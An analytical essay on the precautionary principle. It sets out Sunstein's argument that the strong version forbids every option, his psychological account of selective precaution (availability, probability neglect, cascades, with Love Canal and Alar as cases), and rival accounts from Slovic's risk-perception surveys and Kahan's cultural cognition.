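# Availability, Probability Neglect and the Psychology of Selective Precaution

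## What the precautionary principle says and why its guidance is puzzling

The precautionary principle, whose everyday form is "better safe than sorry", holds that if a chemical, a crop or a power plant might do harm, people should act against the harm without waiting for scientific proof. German environmental policy in the mid-1970s rested on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and the idea apparently received its first international recognition in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982. By the early 2000s some version of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents, and the European Union's treaty made it a basis of environmental policy.

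Supporters of the precautionary principle point to cases where regulators acted too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the chance of lung disease while a causal link was unproven. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong form of the rule gives no direction because it forbids every course of action. He suggested that so many people think otherwise because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Reasoning alone can settle whether the rule forbids everything, but testing his psychological explanation requires experiments and field data. His argument about the rule could be correct even if that explanation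 is wrong.

### Weak and strong versions

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the threat is too small.

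Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and regards it as a truism, since people already fasten seat belts and buy smoke detectors against accidents that will probably never happen to them. It is still useful because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll he cites, nearly one-fifth of Americans agreed that their country should take no costly steps over global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

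The best-known strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the conveners, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It adds that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

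Compared with Rio, the harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible, and the remedy no longer has to be cost-effective. The shift in the burden of proof matters more than either change. Under Rio, missing proof is no reason to wait. Under Wingspread, missing proof counts against the activity. A great deal then depends on what the proponent has to prove, and the Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) gives a demanding answer: "harmlessness". (The Sierra Club's policy also repeats the core of the Rio sentence almost word for word, but without "cost-effective".)

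Many other versions exist. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, on whom Sunstein draws, distinguishes rules that merely permit regulation under uncertainty, rules that require a margin of safety, rules that require the best available technology, and rules that prohibit an activity unless its defenders show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein attacks the strong precautionary principle, at the demanding end of this range. As he describes it, the principle requires governments to restrict an activity that may cause serious harm, even without proof and even at high cost, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's defenders. The harm must be scientifically plausible, so one person's alarm is not enough, but he sets this threshold very low.

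Sunstein believes that many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters hold this view, and he can point to texts that come close. A European conference on the protection of the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. But the Wingspread statement fits less well than he suggests. He quotes it only as far as the burden of proof, and it goes on to call for a democratic process and an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". People who examine a full range of alternatives will probably notice that some of the safer-looking ones carry dangers too. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 go further and call for proportionate measures and a look at costs and benefits, and Sunstein finds them mostly sensible. So his argument applies to official policy only to the extent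 that officials follow the strong rule.

### The paralysis argument

Critics usually complain that precaution costs too much, since a country that spends heavily against every improbable danger will end up poor. Sunstein thinks this complaint is partly right but odd, because if universal precaution leads to a bleak future, the principle would seem to require precautions against that future too. He develops his own objection from this point.

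In *The Paralyzing Principle*, a short version of the argument for a policy magazine, Sunstein (2002) treats the testing of new medicines as the most familiar case. Strict testing protects patients from harmful drugs, but it also causes what critics call the "drug lag", a delay before useful drugs reach the people who need them.

1. A government adopts the strong precautionary principle and applies it to every option that may cause serious harm, its own regulations included.
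2. It considers letting companies sell a new medicine after light testing. A poorly tested drug may injure or kill patients, and nobody can prove that this one will not. The principle forbids light testing.
3. It considers requiring years of tests before any sale. If the medicine works, some patients will die or stay ill who would have recovered with it. Nobody can prove in advance that the medicine is useless, so nobody can prove that the delay is harmless. The principle forbids strict testing.
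4. It considers a moderate amount of testing. Some chance remains that a harmful drug gets through, and some patients still wait for a useful one. Since either may lead to deaths, the principle forbids moderate testing.
5. It considers doing nothing. That leaves some existing level of testing in place, whether light, moderate or strict, and the principle has already forbidden all of these.
6. The principle therefore forbids every option, and a rule that forbids every option gives no reason to prefer one of them.

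The argument needs only the possibility of serious harm on both sides, because the strong principle applies whenever serious harm is possible. It therefore holds whether or not strict testing kills more people than it saves. A defender who replies that untested drugs are plainly the greater danger may be right, but is comparing the likelihood and size of two harms, and so weighing risks against each other. Sunstein supports weighing risks this way but denies that the strong principle recommends it.

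The argument depends mostly on step 1. If the principle applies to what companies do but not to the regulator's restrictions, it clearly recommends strict testing. But this reading leaves out the patients who die waiting, and it needs a reason for doing so. "Better safe than sorry" is not a reason, since those patients are not safe. Philosophers have proposed limiting the principle to certain kinds of danger or certain states of knowledge, and a version with such limits may well escape the argument. As far as I can tell from its wording alone, the principle without them does not.

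Restricting medicines can deprive people of their benefits, and Sunstein argues that regulation can also cause harm in two other ways. It can lead to substitute dangers, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates he cites range from about one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million, so a $200 million rule might lead to between four and thirty deaths. He concedes that researchers dispute both the effect and its mechanism, which makes this the weakest part of his case. But the strong principle applies to any plausible risk, so his argument against it only requires that such deaths be plausible. The medicines example doesn't depend on this effect at all.

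### The puzzle

If the strong principle forbids everything, people who try to follow it should be unable to act, yet campaigners who invoke it against genetically modified crops, pesticides and nuclear power find its guidance obvious. Governments act with similar confidence but guard against different risks. Sunstein cites a comparison by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, in which Europe took more precautions over hormones in beef while the United States took more over mad cow disease in beef and in blood donations.

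This pattern is selective precaution, in which people guard against some risks and ignore others of similar size, including risks that the precautions create. Sunstein calls selectivity "a conceptual inevitability" because no society can be highly precautionary about everything at once. He therefore argues that the principle gives guidance "if and only if" those who apply it wear "blinders" that hide part of the situation.

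The paralysis argument supports the "only if", since anyone who gets a definite answer out of the strong principle must have left out some danger. But it doesn't explain *why* they left it out. Some people do so from self-interest, such as the European farmers Sunstein mentions, who appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors. Others may have decided on reflection that certain harms matter more. Sunstein mainly attributes the omissions to five psychological mechanisms, including the pull of vivid examples and a neglect of probability, and he holds that these make it predictable which dangers people overlook. This half of his case is empirical, and logical arguments about drug testing can't establish it.

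### How to tell a large risk from a small one

Claiming that people ignore risks "of similar size" requires a measure of size. The usual measure is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is 0.01 × $1,980, or $19.80, which is slightly less than the sure loss. He reports that most people would still gladly pay the $20.

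They are not obviously wrong to do so. People buy insurance for the same reason, since one large loss can ruin a household in a way that many small ones do not. Sunstein also holds that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected toll is a single death. Expected value is a useful benchmark, and departures from it call for an explanation, but they need not be mistakes.

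The calculation also requires probabilities, which are sometimes unavailable. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each, and of *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but cannot assign meaningful probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "ignorance" when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A side effect that occurred in one of every thousand patients in a large trial poses a risk in the decision theorists' sense. A compound unlike anything doctors have prescribed leaves them closer to uncertainty. Testing can turn uncertainty into risk, which is part of its purpose. Outside decision theory, "risk" has a looser meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much philosophical writing uses it for any situation in which something bad may or may not happen.

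Ordinary people seldom calculate expected values, and doing so for every decision would be impractical. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people rely on heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard judgment with an easier one. In their example, people judge distance by sharpness, so an object seems nearer the more sharply they see it. This heuristic is generally sound because distant objects do look less sharp, but it also produces a bias, a predictable error in which people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air.

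The difference matters for any psychological account of public fear. Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics "quite useful" in general, but added that they sometimes produce severe and systematic errors. A critic who shows that people judge dangers by a rule of thumb therefore also has to show that the rule misled them in the case at hand.

### When selecting risks is reasonable

Selectivity alone cannot show this, because the paralysis argument implies that even a perfect reasoner must be selective. The question is whether people select for good reasons, and there are several possible ones.

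One danger may be more likely or worse than another, or cheaper to prevent. A smoke detector costs little, so it can be reasonable to buy one while leaving alone hazards that cost more to prevent. Consent can matter too. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the dangers of a liquefied natural gas plant, which people tend not to choose, with those of a fatty diet, which they choose more freely. Someone who knows the death rates may still want stricter rules for the gas plant because its risks are imposed.

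Caution about the unknown is harder to judge. New technologies often come without reliable probabilities, and Sunstein grants that this makes some extra care sensible, but he maintains that people's preoccupation with new risks goes beyond what this reason can justify. He may be right, but this is a claim about degree and needs measurement to support it. Caution about disasters is hard to judge too. According to *Risk Ethics*, people commonly give avoiding very large accidents more priority than a probability-weighted calculation would justify, and worry more about plane crashes than about car accidents. That could reflect a considered view that many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over a year, or just the pictures people see on the news.

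Evidence can separate these possibilities. If people will pay more for protection when a researcher describes the same danger more vividly without adding information, a considered view about disasters does not explain the increase. The medicines case allows a similar check. An official who favours strict testing may never have thought of the patients who wait. If she changes her mind when someone mentions them, she had overlooked a risk. If she had already considered them and can explain why she gives more weight to harm from a bad drug, her critics disagree with her about values and need a different argument.

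## Sunstein's explanation: fear decides which risks count

Sunstein believes that people mostly overlook the same kinds of danger. People who invoke the strong precautionary principle tend to notice new dangers more than old ones, man-made dangers more than natural ones, and the harm an activity may do more than the good it may bring. If people overlooked dangers at random, they would forget the patients who wait for a new medicine as often as they forget the patients a bad medicine harms.

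Sunstein (2005), in *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, wrote that the blinders have "an unmistakable structure" and named five mechanisms that produce it: the availability heuristic, probability neglect, loss aversion, a belief in the benevolence of nature, and system neglect. If the strongest version of his position is right, someone who knows the five mechanisms should be able to predict which side of a regulatory question the public will neglect. Self-interest is largely compatible with this explanation, because he thinks politicians and interest groups exploit the same mechanisms. For example, European farmers who cite precaution need the public to fear American crops.

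### What people overlook, and why

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein applies it to the federal government's 2001 decision on whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Arsenic is well known as a poison (he mentions the film *Arsenic and Old Lace*), so the danger of a lax limit came readily to mind. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that a strict limit could also be dangerous, because the cost of treatment would close some local water systems and leave residents to dig private wells, where the water could contain even more arsenic. That danger did not come readily to mind, because seeing it takes several steps of reasoning and no famous case illustrates it.

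*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, give the example of the sniper attacks around Washington, D.C., in October 2002, when some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. They believe, though they offer no calculation, that such precautions almost certainly raised the risk of death on balance. A driver who pictures the sniper doesn't think about how unlikely an attack is, and so doesn't compare that risk with the ordinary danger of a longer drive.

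*Loss aversion* means weighing a loss from some reference point more heavily than an equal gain. Sunstein thinks it leads people to overlook the benefits that a restriction prevents. Genetically modified crops might damage an existing ecosystem, which people would see as a loss. The crops might also provide cheaper and healthier food, such as "golden rice" for developing countries, but nobody has that food yet, so going without it feels like a missed gain. He treats this as a form of status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the current one. But whether people see a loss depends on their reference point. Today's air seems like an improvement to someone who compares it with the dirtier air of the past, but damaged to someone who compares it with perfectly clean air.

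Loss aversion often accompanies a *belief in the benevolence of nature*. People who hold this belief treat the natural state of things as safe and human interference as the source of danger, so they overlook natural hazards. Sunstein cites an estimate that ionising radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from human sources. This doesn't show that controls on nuclear plants or X-rays are excessive, because the man-made toll may be low partly as a result of those controls.

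*System neglect* means failing to see that an intervention against one risk changes other risks. Sunstein draws on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to choose policies to improve life in a computer-simulated region. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. They added cattle without foreseeing overgrazing, or drilled wells without foreseeing the effects on the environment and then on the food supply. The successful participants either took small, reversible steps or considered the whole set of effects at once.

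Sunstein finds the same pattern in New York City in 1993. Parents demanded that the schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. When the removal kept schools closed for weeks, the parents turned against it. He takes this as evidence that once people see the drawbacks of a precaution, they weigh them much as experts do. The parents may also have changed their minds because the drawbacks now affected them.

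Sunstein calls system neglect "in a way, the largest" of the five points, but it explains the least. Saying that people ignore the side effects of precautions because of system neglect comes close to repeating that they ignore them. Dörner's simulations add some evidence, however, because participants made the error with no real disaster to fear, which suggests that fear is only part of Sunstein's account. Availability and probability neglect help explain why some dangers frighten people, but even a calm official could overlook side effects because of system neglect.

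The mechanisms also overlap, which makes real events hard to interpret. Zeckhauser and Sunstein discuss the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which happened in the same month that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear catastrophe, came out. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer, yet Zeckhauser and Sunstein credit the accident with stopping construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years. They are confident that the coal and oil plants built instead did more harm. All five mechanisms predict opposition to nuclear power after such an accident, so we can't infer from the opposition which of them was at work, or how much of the halt came from fear rather than cost.

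### A wrong probability and no probability

Two people can take the same excessive precaution for different reasons. Suppose the chance of dying on a certain flight is one in ten million, and two travellers cancel their tickets after a crash elsewhere. One remembers the news pictures and puts the chance at one in a thousand. This is an availability error, and the true figure might change his mind. The other knows the correct figure but cancels anyway because she can't stop imagining the fall. This is probability neglect, and she would probably have cancelled even if the chance were one in a million or one in ten thousand.

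Sunstein points out that people who use the availability heuristic do estimate a probability, though it may be wrong. Under probability neglect, they hardly consider how likely the outcome is. He bases the distinction mainly on experiments with electric shocks and with arsenic in drinking water, and he admits that outside the laboratory it will often be hard to know which of the two explains people's behaviour.

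The difference affects what a government should do. Publishing accurate statistics should help people who have overestimated a risk but will do little for people who aren't thinking about likelihood at all. It may even increase fear. Sunstein claims that discussing an improbable danger can raise concern about it, even when most of what is said is trustworthy reassurance, because it makes the danger easier to picture.

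Sunstein's claims about familiarity seem to contradict each other. He holds that people judge familiar risks to be more likely, but also that they tolerate familiar risks more readily than unfamiliar ones. He answers that "familiar" has two senses. Nuclear accidents are familiar in that people can easily think of one, but unfamiliar in that nuclear power, unlike driving, isn't an accepted part of daily life. This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory very flexible. Researchers could take public alarm as evidence that a risk is easy to recall, and public calm as evidence that people are used to it. To test the theory, they have to measure how easily people recall a danger separately from how much they worry about it.

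### How a fear spreads

These mechanisms work within individuals and don't explain why millions of people come to fear the same thing at the same time. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran, an economist who studies how people misrepresent their opinions in public, and Sunstein proposed *availability cascades* as an explanation. In an availability cascade, a belief spreads because repeated public mention of a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads to more public mention.

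Part of the process is informational. Suppose a man called Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts, but he knows little about chemicals and assumes Ames has his reasons, so he believes it too. Cotton would have dismissed the idea if she had heard it from Ames alone, but she accepts it because two people now believe it. By the time Entin considers the matter, all his friends agree, and he concludes that they can't all be wrong. But their agreement is only slightly better evidence than Ames's original opinion, because nobody after Ames investigated anything.

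The other part is reputational. Suppose Cotton remains unconvinced but says the dump is dangerous because she doesn't want her neighbours to think her stupid or callous. The next person to arrive hears three people agree and can't tell that Cotton is pretending, so they take her statement as evidence and become sincerely afraid.

Both parts require people to differ. If everyone had the same knowledge and the same need for approval, they would all change their minds at once or not at all. A cascade grows because the most easily persuaded people change their minds first, which persuades people who needed more convincing. Meanwhile the doubters fall silent, which Kuran and Sunstein call an "unavailability cascade". A resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting can at first find others who agree. As fewer of them speak up, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

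Some people start or spread cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs* and say they work in companies, governments and the press as well as in environmental groups. Corporations that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise a few enormous damages awards. Many of these campaigners sincerely believe what they say, and Kuran and Sunstein grant that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Kuran and Sunstein also don't consider it irrational to trust other people's judgment when one has little information, or to care about one's reputation, so a society of fairly sensible people could end up with a badly mistaken belief.

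### Love Canal

The main example in the article is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were built in the area. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed, and newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health.

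Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The EPA confirmed the finding in early 1978 but did not consider the levels threatening. That June a housewife named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and began going door to door with a petition. The local health department responded with figures from controlled studies but didn't explain them, so residents turned to one another to learn what was happening. This is the informational part of a cascade, in which people who can't interpret the evidence rely on their neighbours' apparent beliefs.

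In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. This precaution caused more fear, and Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents shouted at him that he was killing their children. Within weeks he agreed to relocate 239 families. Scientists soon suggested that the alarm was excessive, but new studies revived it, including one that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked that study to the press before the EPA had reviewed it, and other scientists later rejected it as flawed. In May 1980 President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated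 $13.6 billion.

Kuran and Sunstein regard most of this as an error. They cite follow-up studies by the state health department that found no abnormal health trends among residents, and a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of contamination. They argue that the money could have saved more lives if the government had spent it on fighting smoking and poor diet.

Kuran and Sunstein's reading has weaknesses. Residents in 1978 knew there were chemicals in their basements and did not have the results of studies from 1982, so their fear may have been reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong. Kuran and Sunstein say only that it "remains unproven" that the site endangered anyone, so it may have. They also rely heavily for their version of events on Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who himself rejected the precautionary principle. They argue that officials had strong motives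 to exaggerate, but they don't name one who privately thought the area safe and publicly called it dangerous. Some officials, including Carey, toned down their statements when the scientists spoke up. The informational part of the cascade is therefore better documented than the reputational part.

### Alar

Kuran and Sunstein tell a similar story about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. It contains a small amount of UDMH, which causes cancer. In early 1989, the manufacturer's preliminary tests showed more tumours in rodents given high doses of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated from these results that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC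 had planned for many outlets to repeat the story so that it would "achieve a life of its own".

Demand for apples collapsed, and the industry in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but its announcement came too late to calm people, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States by the end of the year. The agency later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

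Critics dispute this account. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that David Rall and Philip Landrigan, writing in the *Washington Post* in 1998, maintained that "solid science" lay behind the case against Alar. The EPA's numbers also give the critics some support. The NRDC's figures imply that 20 to 26 million children were exposed, and even at the EPA's estimate of one in 250,000, that would mean roughly 80 to 100 cancers. Parents who gave up apples for a few months to avoid such a risk may have overreacted, but government scientists had not ruled out the danger.

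Kuran and Sunstein reply to such objections in advance. They write that their theory doesn't depend on the selected examples and that a reader who disagrees about one case can still accept it. This is a fair defence of the theory, but they chose episodes that illustrate cascades well, so the episodes can't show how often cascades occur or how often they mislead. In another footnote they "plead guilty" to relying on the reader's own availability heuristic.

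### What Sunstein concedes

The availability heuristic can make people too calm as well as too fearful. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that when no example of a danger comes to mind, people take it too lightly and fail to act. For example, collisions with deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996 and injured many more, but Kuran and Sunstein note that the news media seldom mention them, and people still think of deer as harmless.

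Memories can also lead people to take too little precaution. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein argued in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people who remember false alarms may ignore a real one, as some residents of New Orleans did before Hurricane Katrina. He also blamed unrealistic optimism and wishful thinking. To increase precaution, he wanted officials to remind people of vivid cases in which things did go wrong. His theory therefore implies that the public's fears follow what is memorable more closely than what is likely, not that the public is too fearful in general.

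Sunstein also separates how people reach a conclusion from whether it is true. He believes probability neglect helps convince people that precaution requires controls on greenhouse gases, yet he writes that such controls "seem to be warranted by the facts". Someone may support a good policy because of a frightening image, so anyone who wants to dismiss a fear still has to examine the danger.

In his largest concession, Sunstein later accepted a narrower precautionary principle that covers only catastrophic harms. The 2003 article already contains some of the reasoning. There he considered *minimax*, a rule for decisions under uncertainty by which regulators choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He found it plausible as a defence of some precautions, such as aggressive steps against global warming, but he had three reservations. First, people who mean minimax should defend it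 rather than a vaguer principle. Second, following the rule directs money toward the least understood dangers, because regulators must assume the worst about them. Third, research can turn uncertainty into risk, and may be wiser than reacting to the worst case when the reaction creates dangers of its own.

A principle limited to catastrophes avoids the paralysis argument in many cases. Strict drug testing causes some deaths, but it doesn't threaten a catastrophe, so the narrower principle would not forbid it. The argument still applies when every option carries some chance of catastrophe. If giving up nuclear power makes disastrous warming more likely, and keeping it risks a disastrous accident, regulators have to compare the two risks, and a rule against catastrophe gives them no way to do so.

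### Claims that evidence can test

Sunstein's explanation combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

1. Ease of recall distorts people's judgments of risk. Their estimates should rise when examples become easier to remember while the true frequency stays the same. A rise counts as a distortion only if the examples carry no real information about the danger.
2. Strong emotion makes people neglect probability. A tenfold increase in likelihood should change their behaviour less when the outcome is horrifying than when it is dull.
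3. People give too much weight to losses, to harm that someone causes by acting, and to man-made harm. An experimenter can hold the harm constant and vary only its description or its cause. Extra weight need not be *too much* weight, since a person may have moral reasons for it.
4. Fear of one risk displaces concern about others. Sunstein's evidence mostly concerns a narrower effect, in which a vivid image drives out the thought that the disaster is improbable. For fear itself to act as a blinder, someone who becomes more afraid of nuclear power would also have to pay less attention to coal. If she becomes more worried about both, this part of the explanation fails.
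5. These biases shape what governments do. Officials also answer to courts, budgets, lobbies and voters' considered values. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, for one, objects that availability can't explain why different groups remember different dangers in the first place. Biases that appear reliably in a laboratory might therefore account for very little actual regulation.

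## The view that public fears express values

Kahan's objection is part of a rival explanation of public fear, which he defended with the psychologist Paul Slovic and the scholars Donald Braman and John Gastil. They agree with Sunstein that ordinary people and experts rank dangers differently, but they doubt that error explains most of the difference. A woman who calls nuclear power riskier than driving may know that cars kill more people but have concerns that death statistics don't address. She may think it worse for hundreds of people to die at once in an accident they never agreed to risk, or she may dislike the kind of society that large, centrally managed power plants serve.

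Slovic's surveys mainly concern which harms people mind most. Kahan's research compares people who have different ideas of a good society.

### How people rate hazards

The surveys grew out of a disagreement with the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to use statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr assumed that trial and error had already brought society close to the best balance of risk and benefit. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that provide the same benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues doubted his assumption, so in 1978 they asked people directly.

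Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure, which they later repeated.

1. The participants were 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, vaccinations and nuclear power.
2. Some of them scored each item for its risk of death. The least risky item got 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. The others scored benefits to society in the same way.
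3. All of them said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be.
4. They then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: how voluntary the risk was, how immediate, how well the people exposed to it understood it, how well science understood it, how controllable, how new, how catastrophic (killing many people at once), how much people dreaded it, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal.
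5. The researchers averaged the ratings and looked for qualities that rose and fell together across the 30 items. They used factor analysis, a technique that replaces many overlapping measures with a few underlying dimensions.

Two dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings. The larger (59 per cent), later called *unknown risk*, ran from old, voluntary and familiar hazards to new, involuntary and poorly understood ones. The smaller (21 per cent), later called *dread risk*, mostly reflected how likely a mishap was to kill, and to a lesser extent how catastrophic and how dreaded the hazard was. Nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions.

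Slovic's 1987 review in *Science*, which mapped 81 hazards, made the two factors famous. By then the dread factor also included lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Slovic and colleagues considered dread the more important factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

### Do people simply get the deaths wrong?

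*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared perceived risk with the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Laypeople's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. But the researchers could predict the ratings of the League members and of a group of students almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the participants' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

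Ignorance of the death toll doesn't fully explain the gap. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers were roughly similar to the technical figures, but their ratings of "risk" departed from their own estimates. This is good evidence for Slovic's view, because someone who gives a low death toll for a hazard and still calls it very risky must be taking something else into account.

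Nuclear power is a harder case, because people also disagreed with the experts about facts. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. The figures aren't fully comparable, since "prompt" excludes people who would die of cancer years later. Still, a belief about how many people an accident would kill is true or false regardless of the believer's values. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the excess fear of nuclear power to these expectations of disaster, which is close to what Sunstein would say.

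Slovic and colleagues offer a different reading of Three Mile Island, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein treat as a case of overreaction. Risk analysts had proposed measuring an accident's cost to society as *N*^*a*, where *N* is the number of deaths and *a* is greater than 1, so that one accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each. No formula of this kind fits Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths but damaged a whole industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident also provides information about possible future trouble. If experts have called a plant safe and it then leaks, a sensible person may trust them less about every other plant. This could be an overreaction, but that depends on how much the accident revealed about the other plants, which can't be judged from the small death toll alone.

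### How well the pattern has held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The 30 items came out in much the same order of risk, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Two factors similar to those found in 1978 accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings. The dread factor's share had grown from 21 to 37 per cent, and the factor now included involuntary and uncontrollable hazards. Together the two factors explained about 60 per cent of the differences in perceived risk. The agreement is strong for two studies 35 years apart, although both samples were small and leaned liberal.

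Other findings did not replicate. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted to reduce the risk, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet on average they found the current level of risk roughly acceptable. Explaining selective precaution means explaining which risks people want to guard against, and in 2013 perceived risk hardly predicted that.

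People often summarise this research by saying that the public fears whatever is new, involuntary and beyond its control. The data support this less well than they support the importance of dread. In 1978 newness, voluntariness and controllability each had almost no correlation with perceived risk, while dread had a correlation of 0.64. In 2013 hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed *less* risky. (Newness did go with higher perceived risk once Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other qualities constant, but so did controllability, and dread no longer made a significant difference. With nine overlapping qualities and only 30 items, such estimates are unstable.)

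The participants supplied both the dread ratings and the risk ratings, so a correlation between them can't show that dread makes people see more risk. People may dread nuclear power because they already believe it is very dangerous. The researchers also chose the nine qualities for participants to rate. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky simply asked people which hazards were alike, the answers produced a different map, with homicide near war and terrorism despite a very different profile on the rated qualities. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

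Fox-Glassman and Weber add that averages can make people look more consistent than they are. The average rating for handguns, for example, conceals any disagreement between gun owners and people who want to ban guns. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky complained in 1982 that such surveys ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Kahan later tried to test their idea with the methods of experimental psychology.

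### Cultural cognition

*Cultural cognition* is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. People can do this without intending to. Kahan usually measures these values on two scales, one running from a preference for hierarchy to a preference for equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. Someone who admires private enterprise has a reason to doubt that factories are poisoning a river, because accepting the claim would justify restrictions on an activity she respects, but a person who blames industry for inequality finds the same claim easy to accept.

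Kahan (2005), in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, calls Sunstein's theory the "irrational weigher model". Sunstein was responding to economists who assume that people weigh risks and benefits sensibly, and he argued that people weigh them badly. Kahan's group thinks both sides neglect the prior question of what an activity means to the people who judge it, and calls its alternative the cultural evaluator model.

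The view that public fears express values challenges the availability explanation in particular. Suppose two neighbours follow the same news for a year, reading about both school shootings and householders who drove off burglars with a gun. Asked about gun control, one remembers the shootings and the other remembers the householders. Each judges by the examples that come to mind, as Tversky and Kahneman describe, and they reach opposite conclusions. The availability heuristic explains how each got from the examples to the conclusion, but not why they remembered different examples. If their values made the difference, availability is still real, but it operates only after values have influenced what each neighbour remembers. Experiments on memory can answer the separate question of whether ease of recall changes people's judgments at all.

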